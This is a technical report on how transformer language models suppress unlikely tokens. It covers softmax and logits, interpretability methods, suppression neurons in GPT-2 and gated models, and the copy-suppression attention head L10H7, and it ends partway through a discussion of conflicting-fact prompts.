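# How language models suppress unlikely tokens: the attenuation account and its rivals

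## How a language model assigns a low probability to a token

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens the model can read and predict. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability and almost every other token a very small one. Suppression means any process inside the model that makes a token less probable. On the usual account, parts of the network do this by lowering the scores of wrong tokens or by weakening the signals that favour them, and this report calls both attenuation. Other accounts give a different cause for the low probabilities, and telling the accounts apart requires some knowledge of how the model computes probabilities.

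Most tokens have a low probability at any given position. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and more recent vocabularies are several times larger. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists 248,320 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma 4. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the average token in Qwen3.5 gets about four in a million, but the distribution is very uneven. Kadav and colleagues sorted the predictions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, at 8,176 positions in Wikipedia text. Tokens with a probability of 1% or more, of which there can be at most a hundred at one position, held 84.8% of the total probability. Tokens below one in a million held 0.2%. An account of suppression therefore has to explain both why a plausible wrong answer gets a lower probability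 than the right one and why some 200,000 irrelevant tokens get almost none.

### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers fixed in training, which has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At every token position, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

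Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add vectors to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of those vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Each consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a learned input pattern and a learned output vector. A neuron's activation is usually higher when the residual stream matches its input pattern more closely. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 40 layers, each with 40 heads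 and 13,824 neurons (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*). That makes 1,600 heads and about 553,000 neurons, any of which could in principle raise or lower a given token's probability.

Plain addition is standard but not universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes a residual stream split into parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every layer. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the mixing matters in the smaller model of that family, which has four streams and 43 layers. Switching off the mixing in the last 21 layers raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, while switching it off in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%. Plain addition therefore describes this model's later layers fairly well but its earlier layers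 badly.

After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both give the vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries (40 for 1,600 entries), and then multiply each entry by a learned constant.

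The model now scores every token in the vocabulary. Each token $i$ has an unembedding vector $w_i$, also learned, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the normalised final state $h$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

This score is the token's logit. A dot product is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. A token therefore gets a low logit when the final state is nearly at right angles to its unembedding vector or points away from it. GPT-2 has 50,257 unembedding vectors in 1,600 dimensions, so the vectors overlap heavily, and a component can hardly change one token's logit without changing those of many others.

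### From logits to probabilities

The last step is the softmax function, which raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Exponentiating makes every value positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to one. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 13.8 points higher is about a million times as probable.

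Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit has no effect at all, because the factor $e^c$ appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(z_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(z_i)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_i$$

*AutoTool* (2025) proves the converse, that two sets of logits with identical probabilities can differ only by a constant. Only the differences between logits carry information, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Kadav and colleagues used this to compress models. They subtracted the same vector from all of a model's unembedding vectors, which shifts every logit at a given position by an equal amount. In the six models with an ordinary softmax, the predictions stayed the same to within rounding error. The exception was Gemma 4, which squeezes its logits into a limited range before the softmax.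 A constant added before the squeeze does not cancel, because the squeeze reduces large logits more than small ones.

Two models with identical predictions can therefore give the same wrong token different logits, such as 2 in one model and −3 in the other, so a logit is low only relative to the same model's logits for other tokens.

For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, the right answer might have a logit of 3, a wrong answer 2, and an irrelevant token 0.

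| Change | Logits | Right | Wrong | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Lower the wrong token by 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Raise the right token by 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.0064 |
| Add 5 to all three | 8, 7, 5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.035 |

Lowering the wrong token's logit by 2 cuts its probability from 0.26 to 0.045. Raising the right token's logit by 2 cuts it to 0.047, though the wrong token's own logit has not moved. Anyone who watched only the wrong token's probability would find it hard to say which of these had happened. The logarithm of a token's probability makes the reason plain:

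$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The probability falls if the token's own logit goes down or if the sum over the whole vocabulary goes up.

In the table, the irrelevant token's probability distinguishes the two changes, since it ends at 0.045 after one and at 0.0064 after the other. But if the network had raised the right token and the irrelevant token by 2 each, the logits would be 5, 2 and 2. These differ from 3, 0 and 0 by a constant, so all three probabilities would match those in the second row exactly. In a full-sized model, lowering one token's logit by 2 likewise gives the same probabilities as raising all the others by 2. To find out which the network did, researchers have to examine what the components inside it contribute.

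### Four ways to look inside

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. It produces a full set of logits for that layer, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as the model's prediction if nothing more were added to the stream. Repeating this at every layer shows how a token's logit changes through the network and at what depth it falls below those of other tokens. The method relies on the layers adding to a shared vector, which tends to keep intermediate states in roughly the same coordinates as the final one. A refinement called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction to each intermediate state. *interpreting GPT* presents the logit lens as a partial view,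 since a state can hold information that does not appear as a preference for any token.

Direct logit attribution splits a token's final logit into the amounts contributed by individual components. This is possible because the final state is a sum of the components' outputs, and the dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. A single head's contribution is the dot product of its output, scaled as the final normalisation scaled the whole stream in that run, with the token's unembedding vector. The wrong answer's logit of 2 might consist of 5 points from one head, −3.5 from another and 0.5 from everything else. If the second head also took 3.5 points off every other token, it would have no effect on any probability, so a negative contribution alone does not show suppression. For this reason, researchers often attribute the difference between two tokens'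 logits, which Ferrando and colleagues call direct logit difference attribution. Both versions count only what a component adds to the logits directly, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls a direct effect, and leave out its influence on later layers.

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many other inputs, and then run the rest of the network. If the wrong token becomes more probable, the component had been suppressing it, directly or indirectly. Unlike attribution, ablation includes indirect effects, because later layers compute with the altered residual stream. The average is often the safer replacement, since zeros can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use.

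In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two different inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the same place in the other, and measures how much the prediction changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying a feed-forward layer's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another changes the answer from "Italy" to "France". The copied state can be the output of a single component or the whole residual stream at some layer. To study suppression, a researcher can copy a state from a run in which a token is improbable into a run in which it is likely, and check whether the token's probability falls.

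### Two meanings of attenuation, and three rivals

"Attenuation" can mean either that something in the network lowers a wrong token's logit (its score), or that the vector carrying that token through the network gets shorter, which weakens the signal.

A simplified version of the three-token example, with a two-entry state and no final normalisation, shows the difference. The right token's unembedding vector is (1, 0), the wrong token's is (0, 1), and the irrelevant token's is (0, 0). The final state is (3, 2), which gives the logits 3, 2 and 0 as before. Suppose that one attention head contributed all of the wrong token's 2 points by adding the vector (0, 2) to the state.

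A later component can lower the wrong token's logit by adding (0, −2). The state becomes (3, 0) and the token's probability falls to 0.045. The component could also add (0, −6) instead, which would take the logit to −4 and make the token far less likely than if the head had never favoured it.

Alternatively, the head's own output can shrink, for instance because the head puts less weight on the earlier word that introduced the wrong token. At half its length the output is (0, 1), the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.11. At zero length the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.045. The output can't shrink any further, so shrinking can remove the head's contribution to the token's logit but can't make it negative. Halving the entire state instead would raise the wrong token's probability to 0.33, because it would also halve the right token's lead, and in a real model the final normalisation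 would restore the length anyway.

Both senses can describe a single event. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some neurons and heads read information from the residual stream and add back its negative, which frees space for other uses. A component that adds (0, −1) to a stream containing (0, 2) both shortens the signal and lowers the logit. Evidence for attenuation in one sense may therefore be evidence for it in the other, but this has to be shown case by case.

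Three other accounts compete with attenuation. In the promotion account, wrong tokens get low probabilities because the network raises the logits of other tokens, which reduces the wrong tokens' share after the softmax. In the whole-vocabulary account, components adjust every token's logit at once. For example, Ferrando and colleagues mention neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. In the rotation account, which draws on *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026), the internal state rotates away from a wrong token while the vectors involved keep roughly the same length.

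## The attenuation account and the neurons that support it

On the attenuation account in its strongest form, wrong tokens have low probabilities because specific neurons and attention heads detect them as candidates and write against them. By the late layers, the residual stream usually favours several tokens at once. When a suppressing component reads from the stream that a wrong token is among them, it adds a vector that points away from that token's unembedding vector. A component with activation $a$ and output vector $o$ changes the logit of token $i$ by

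$$\Delta z_i = a\,(w_i \cdot o)$$

before the rescaling in the final normalisation. If the activation is positive, the logit falls for every token whose unembedding vector $w_i$ points away from $o$. That is attenuation in the first sense, and in the second sense too if the new vector cancels part of one that an earlier layer added.

The attenuation account is a reconstruction from what interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, report about particular components, and from what rival papers argue against. The researchers write of suppression, depletion or sharpening, and none of the studies behind the account defends a general theory called attenuation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) come closest to stating the account in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They claim that late feed-forward layers build predictions by suppressing tokens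 as well as promoting them, which amends an earlier view that these layers work by promotion.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found evidence that a few specific components carry out the suppression. They told the chat version of Llama 2 to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade it to give the correct answer. They divided the model into more than 1,000 components and ranked them by how much each helped to suppress the answer. About 35 were enough to produce the full suppression. But the suppressed token was a correct answer that an instruction had ruled out, so the experiment covers a special case rather than unlikely tokens in general.

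Marín argues against a version of the account in the second sense, in which the network makes one answer's pathway "louder" than another's. Right and wrong answers would then differ in signal strength. Marín presents this as one of two possibilities and does not attribute it to anyone.

### The argument from training

The way models learn gives a reason to expect suppressing components. In training, a model predicts each next token of a real text. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is $y$, the loss is

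$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

The gradient of the loss tells how fast the loss grows as each logit grows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves the logits in the opposite direction. It raises the correct token's logit in proportion to one minus that token's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. In the earlier example with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the push is 0.29 upwards for the correct token, 0.26 downwards for the wrong one and 0.035 downwards for the irrelevant one.

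Since heads and neurons act on the logits through the residual stream, the push on the final state $h$ matters more to them. Leaving out the final normalisation, it is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

The change that reduces the loss fastest adds the correct token's unembedding vector and subtracts the probability-weighted average of all the unembedding vectors. It subtracts more of a wrong token's vector when that token is more probable. Training therefore favors a component that detects when a wrong token is likely and writes in the direction opposite that token's unembedding vector, as the attenuation account requires.

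Under the same formula, training puts very little pressure on the model to build such components for the rest of the vocabulary. A token with a probability of one in a million gets a downward push of one millionth. In Kadav and colleagues' Phi-4-mini predictions, tokens below that level together held 0.2% of the probability, so if the model were trained at those positions, the combined push on them would average 0.002, a fifth of the push on a single wrong token with a probability of 1%.

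These tokens' probabilities fell to near zero during training. Analyses of training from scratch usually assume that a new model gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, about 0.00002 each in GPT-2. Training then pushes a wrong token down only slightly at any one position, but it pushes a rare token down at almost every position, because a rare token is almost always wrong. The network can respond by lowering rare tokens everywhere, without a component that recognises them in context. This is closer to the whole-vocabulary account.

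The pushes on the logits also add up to zero, so the upward push on the correct token is as large as all the downward pushes combined. The gradient argument therefore doesn't favor attenuation over promotion. Where a wrong token is a serious competitor, it gives as much reason to expect components that promote the correct token as components that suppress the wrong one.

### What happens when training pushes down an unlikely token

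Some fine-tuning methods, which adjust a model after its main training, push chosen tokens down deliberately. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For the rejected response, it applies the gradient with its sign reversed. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what such a step does. If $r$ is the rejected token and $\eta$ the size of the step, the logits change by

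$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token}$$

The rejected token's logit falls. All the other logits rise, each in proportion to its token's probability, so the most probable token gains the most. In the three-token example, a step of size 1 against the irrelevant token has these effects:

| | Right | Wrong | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 3 | 2 | 0 |
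| Change in logit | +0.71 | +0.26 | −0.96 |
| Probability before | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Probability after | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.0075 |

The wrong token's logit rises, but its probability falls because the right token's logit rises more. The wrong token loses about two and a half times as much probability as the irrelevant token, which was the target. If the step had lowered only the irrelevant token's logit, the wrong token's probability would have risen slightly.

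Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier with fixed input features, they proved that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most probable of the other tokens always gains. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. If one token already holds most of the probability, as is common in language models, all the others tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the rejected token was already unlikely.

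They tested this on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely, even the preferred ones, and the probability moved to the model's own top choices. The log probability of a sequence made of the most probable token at each step rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The effect weakened when they first trained the model on both the preferred and rejected responses, which made the rejected ones less unlikely before DPO began.

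Ordinary next-token training has no rejected tokens, so the squeezing effect cannot explain how a model's tail first forms. The effect also occurs outside DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points to reversed gradients in unlearning, which trains a model to forget something, and in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that were already unlikely.

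According to the attenuation account, a training step that lowers the probability of one unlikely token can also make thousands of others less likely without targeting them.

### Suppression neurons in GPT-2

The neurons themselves provide stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues studied five versions of GPT-2 medium, each with 98,304 neurons, that differed only in their random seed. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by every token's unembedding vector to approximate how much the neuron changes that token's logit per unit of activation. They classified neurons by the distribution of the resulting 50,257 values, one per token.

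They used the variance, skew and kurtosis. If the effects $x_i$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the other two are

$$\text{skew} = \text{average of } \left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \text{average of } \left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron a suppression neuron if its effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis and negative skew. Suppose that a neuron takes one point off 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 and does not change the rest. Its kurtosis is about 1,000, because a few tokens lie very far from the average, and its skew is about −32, because they all lie below it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew, because it raises a small set of tokens. A partition neuron has high variance, because it raises one large part of the vocabulary and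 lowers another. If it adds one point to half of the tokens and takes one off the other half, its variance is 1, compared with 0.001 for the suppression neuron above.

One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis and has little effect on most other tokens. A prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually represent years, and another neuron lowers them. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that do not.

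Prediction neurons become more and more common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where there is a sudden shift to suppression neurons. The pattern was nearly the same in all five models. It might have been an artifact of GPT-2 using the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, but Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, which use separate vectors.

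Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. The neuron that lowers years is thus most active just before a year, where it works against the correct token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a token is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens together give a better estimate than any one of them. This fits the gradient argument well. If earlier layers raise years too much in some contexts, training favors a neuron that lowers years in those contexts, even though the next token sometimes is a year. But it does not fit the account's strongest form, because the neurons detect plausible candidates, right or wrong, and whether a candidate loses depends on what all the other components add.

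Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that attenuate in the second sense, by shortening a vector. Attention heads often put most of their weight on the first token of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector from that token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. More weight on the first token leaves less for the others, so the head's output shrinks. When the researchers removed the positive activation of one neuron in layer 4, a head in layer 5 put less weight on the first token and the head's output grew longer. Such a neuron shrinks the head's whole output, so it suppresses a wrong token only if the head was making one more likely.

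### The final layers

Suppression neurons also become more common in the late layers of models other than GPT-2 medium. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families. Prediction neurons were most numerous about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. In the Phi models, suppression neurons reached about 25% of the neurons in a layer, several times their share in the other two families.

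Lad and colleagues propose that these layers form a last stage of processing, which removes the many features in the residual stream that helped build the prediction but are no longer useful, and sharpens the distribution. They call this stage residual sharpening. To support this, they compared logit lens predictions from each layer with the model's final output. The predictions kept getting closer to the output after prediction neurons had become rarer, and in some models they did so faster than before.

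The name "sharpening" does not fit all of Lad and colleagues' measurements. They tracked the entropy of the intermediate predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Sharpening should lower entropy, but in some Pythia models it rose in the final layers, which suggests that these layers were reducing the model's confidence in its top token. They conclude that suppression neurons may either sharpen the prediction by making lower-ranked tokens less likely or flatten it by making the top token less likely.

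Lowering the right token's score by half a point in the three-token example cuts its probability from 0.71 to 0.59 and raises the wrong token's from 0.26 to 0.36. A neuron that flattens the prediction makes nearly every wrong token more probable, so finding a suppression neuron in the last layer is not enough to show that it makes wrong tokens less probable.

Lad and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict whether the next token would be the ending "-ing" from the activations of prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. So at least some suppression neurons carry good information about when the token is coming, which is consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues had seen. To test the stages, Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones. These changes disturb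 everything a layer does, so they cannot isolate the effect of the suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues describe their evidence for the stages as tentative.

### Gated neurons and later evidence

Both studies date from 2024 and rely on older designs. GPT-2's neurons have one input pattern each, but Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other later models use gated neurons, which have two. A gated neuron's activation is

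$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream and $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are the two input patterns. (Gemma uses a similar function in place of Swish.) Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. A gated neuron that looks like a suppression neuron by its output weights will then raise the very tokens it seems built to lower.

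*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares what neurons read with what they write in 12 gated models of up to 9 billion parameters. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An enrichment neuron writes roughly what it reads, and a depletion neuron writes roughly the opposite. Of all the types, depletion neurons are closest to the component that the attenuation account describes, because they detect a direction in the residual stream and remove some of it.

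In all 12 models, the median similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. The late layers thus tend to remove the directions they read, but few neurons are clear cases. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze treat as representative, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read. More than 80% of these belong to one type, which reinforces the direction when some further condition is met. Depletion neurons are few and occur mostly in the last few layers.

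They also point out a difference from GPT-2, where neurons that write the opposite of what they read sit mostly in the early layers. Most of GPT-2's late suppression neurons therefore probably do not work by reading a token's direction and cancelling it, and must detect candidate tokens less directly.

One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how hard the type is to interpret. Its output vector points away from the token "again". The neuron is often strongly active just before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where it lowers "again", a similar word that would be wrong. But after a word such as "once", where "again" is a natural continuation, the neuron raises it. The gate's input is slightly below zero in these contexts, and Swish keeps it slightly negative. The activation therefore becomes negative, and the neuron subtracts a vector that points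 away from "again". Another neuron in the same model raises "when" if the stream contains other words about time, and lowers it if the stream contains neither "when" nor such words. Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons that they expected to be easy to interpret, so others may well behave even less consistently.

Recent work also examines how such neurons arise. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if separately trained models contain neurons that activate on the same inputs. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model passed their test, but almost all of the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tracks universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 Small models. Their share of all neurons grew from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71%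 at three quarters. In the last two layers, more than 90% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next.

Nandan and colleagues do not count suppression neurons separately. If the later layers of GPT-2 Small resemble those of GPT-2 medium, many of their universal neurons are suppression neurons, which probably form early in training and persist. When they set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, while removing non-universal neurons had little effect. By far the largest changes came from the first layer, where suppression neurons are rare. This is only weak evidence against the importance of the final layers, since every later layer depends on the first, but it offers no particular support for their importance either.

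### How much of the tail these neurons could explain

Most of this evidence concerns weights. A negative weight pattern shows what a neuron can do when it is active, but not how much it contributes to the low probabilities across the vocabulary. If the leading token has a probability of 80%, a token with a probability of one in a million has a logit about 13.6 points lower. None of these studies measures how much of that gap comes from suppression neurons.

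The number is probably small for most tokens. High kurtosis means that a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens, so covering some 200,000 irrelevant ones would take a great many neurons, all active at the same position. Suppression neurons also tend to be active when their tokens are plausible. The open-parenthesis neuron may well explain why an open parenthesis ends up slightly less likely than a comma where either could come next. But in the middle of a word, where an open parenthesis is very unlikely, the same pattern implies that the neuron should be mostly inactive, so something else must be keeping the logit low.

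A defender of the account could reply that when a quarter of a layer consists of suppression neurons, as in the Phi models, their weaker effects on other tokens might together amount to several points. Partition neurons also affect many more tokens, since one of them can lower every token that does not begin with a space, including tens of thousands that were never plausible. But a neuron that lowers half of the vocabulary has not detected a wrong candidate, and the more of the tail a defender attributes to such neurons, the closer the account comes to the whole-vocabulary account.

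## Attention heads that lower the logits of particular tokens

Attention heads, unlike neurons, read earlier positions in the text directly, and some of them lower the logits of tokens that occur there. Researchers first noticed these heads because they seemed to make the model's predictions worse. In GPT-2 Small, a few heads consistently lower the logit of the right answer in sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Other heads reduce repetition. If "Barack Obama" has already appeared in a text, they make "Obama" less likely after the next "Barack".

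McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced both oddities to one general rule. They call a head negative if it mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they analyzed one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, in detail. The name means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, so the head is in the second-to-last of the model's 12 layers.

### What L10H7 does

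In the sentence "All's fair in love and war", the layers before L10H7 predict that "love" will follow "and". This prediction is reasonable because a word that has occurred once in a text is more likely than usual to occur again. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" therefore points partly along the unembedding vector of "love".

L10H7 compares this state with the states at earlier positions and puts much of its attention on the word "love". It then adds a vector to the residual stream at "and" that points away from the unembedding vector of "love". This lowers the logit of "love", leaving "war" with the higher logit. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing note in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the paper, that the model completes the phrase as "love and love" when the researchers ablate L10H7.

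McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This is attenuation in the first sense, and also in the second when it cancels what earlier layers added. L10H7 needs no information about proverbs to do this. The same rule applies to "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the head lowers the logit for a second "Adobe" and so makes "passwords" more likely.

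McDougall and colleagues checked how common the pattern is in ordinary web text. They sampled from the 5% of positions where L10H7 improved the prediction most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, an earlier token was among the model's top ten predictions before layer 10, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

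### Evidence from the weights

The head's learned matrices allow a test that does not depend on any particular text. Let $e_j$ be the output of the first feed-forward layer when it receives token $j$ on its own, and let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. If the head puts all its attention on token $j$, it changes the logit of token $i$ by

$$A_{ij} = w_i^\top W_{OV}\, e_j$$

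apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. The result is a table with 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns. The diagonal entry $A_{jj}$ is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, which would happen by chance for about one token in 5,000. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%.

A second matrix, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends. If the state at the current position equals the unembedding vector of token $i$, an earlier token $j$ gets the attention score

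$$B_{ij} = w_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$$

Copy suppression requires the head to attend to "love" more than to any other token when the model predicts "love", so each diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true of 95.72% of rows.

The head responds to the tokens the model is predicting, not just to tokens that resemble the current one. The high diagonal alone doesn't show this, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with $e_i$ (which represents a token the model has just read) in place of the unembedding vector $w_i$ (which represents a token it is about to predict) and found a much weaker match.

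The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their". This makes sense if the head's role is to correct indiscriminate copying, since one "the" in a text hardly changes the chance of another.

Both calculations idealise the head's inputs. In real text, a position holds information about its surroundings as well as its own token, and a head divides its attention among many positions. McDougall and colleagues collected cases from web text in which L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on one earlier token. In 78.24% of these cases, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. The logit of a closely related token often fell even further. When the head attended to "prisons", for example, it lowered the logit of "prison" most. So the head acts on a word together with its variants, such as its plural and capitalised forms.

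### The ablation behind the 76.9% figure

McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of L10H7's effect on predictions could be explained by copy suppression. They removed everything from the head's output that did not fit the description of copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

Let $r_S$ be the vector that the head adds from an earlier position $S$, and $w_S$ the unembedding vector of the token there. A filter on positions kept only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their averages. A filter on directions then kept only the part of each vector that lowers the logit of its own token:

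$$r_S \;\rightarrow\; \min\left(0,\ \frac{r_S \cdot w_S}{\lVert w_S\rVert^2}\right) w_S$$

In the proverb, the filtered head can still lower the logit of "love" because "love" appears earlier. If the head also raised the logit of "war" directly, the filter would remove that contribution.

They measured the change in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If $p_i$ is a token's normal probability and $q_i$ its probability after the intervention, the divergence is

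$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

They measured the average divergence after filtering, $D_{\text{filter}}$, and after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its mean, $D_{\text{mean}}$. The share of the effect that the filtered head preserves is $1 - D_{\text{filter}}/D_{\text{mean}}$. This was 76.9% with both filters, 95.2% with the filter on positions alone, and 81.1% with the filter on directions alone. L10H7's effect thus comes almost entirely from a few strongly predicted tokens, but its output for those tokens does more than lower their own logits. For the 1% of predictions that depended most on the head, the two filters together preserved 88.1%.

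Copy suppression explains an impressive share of attention head L10H7's effect for a language model component, but the share depends on the measure. It explains 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but 45% when the changes in loss are counted by absolute size, so that improvements and deteriorations do not cancel. The difference matters because L10H7 worsens the prediction at almost as many positions as it improves it. A score of 50% would mean little, because the filters used to isolate copy suppression also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though L10H7 scored highest. Ablation results are also harder to interpret because later components may compensate for a missing head, which researchers call self-repair.

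The account of the head's attention is incomplete, despite the 95.72% figure. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the part of the current state that lies along each earlier token's unembedding vector, they preserved just 25% of the effect. A less strict version preserved 61%. The head also uses other information in the residual stream to detect which tokens the model is predicting, and they name this gap as the main limitation of their work.

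Unlikely tokens also barely affect the divergence, because it weights every token by its probability. If removing L10H7 made a one-in-a-million token ten times as likely and left the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, the divergence would be less than 0.00001. The 76.9% therefore describes the head's effect on plausible tokens.

### Copies, true or false

An experiment on conflicting facts might suggest that L10H7 detects falsehoods. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gave a model prompts that contradicted what it had learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" or recall "Apple". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this work with 10,000 such prompts, and GPT-2 Small gave the true answer 412 times. Multiplying by five the attention that L10H7 and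 a similar head, L11H10, put on the false answer raised the number of true answers to 5,032.

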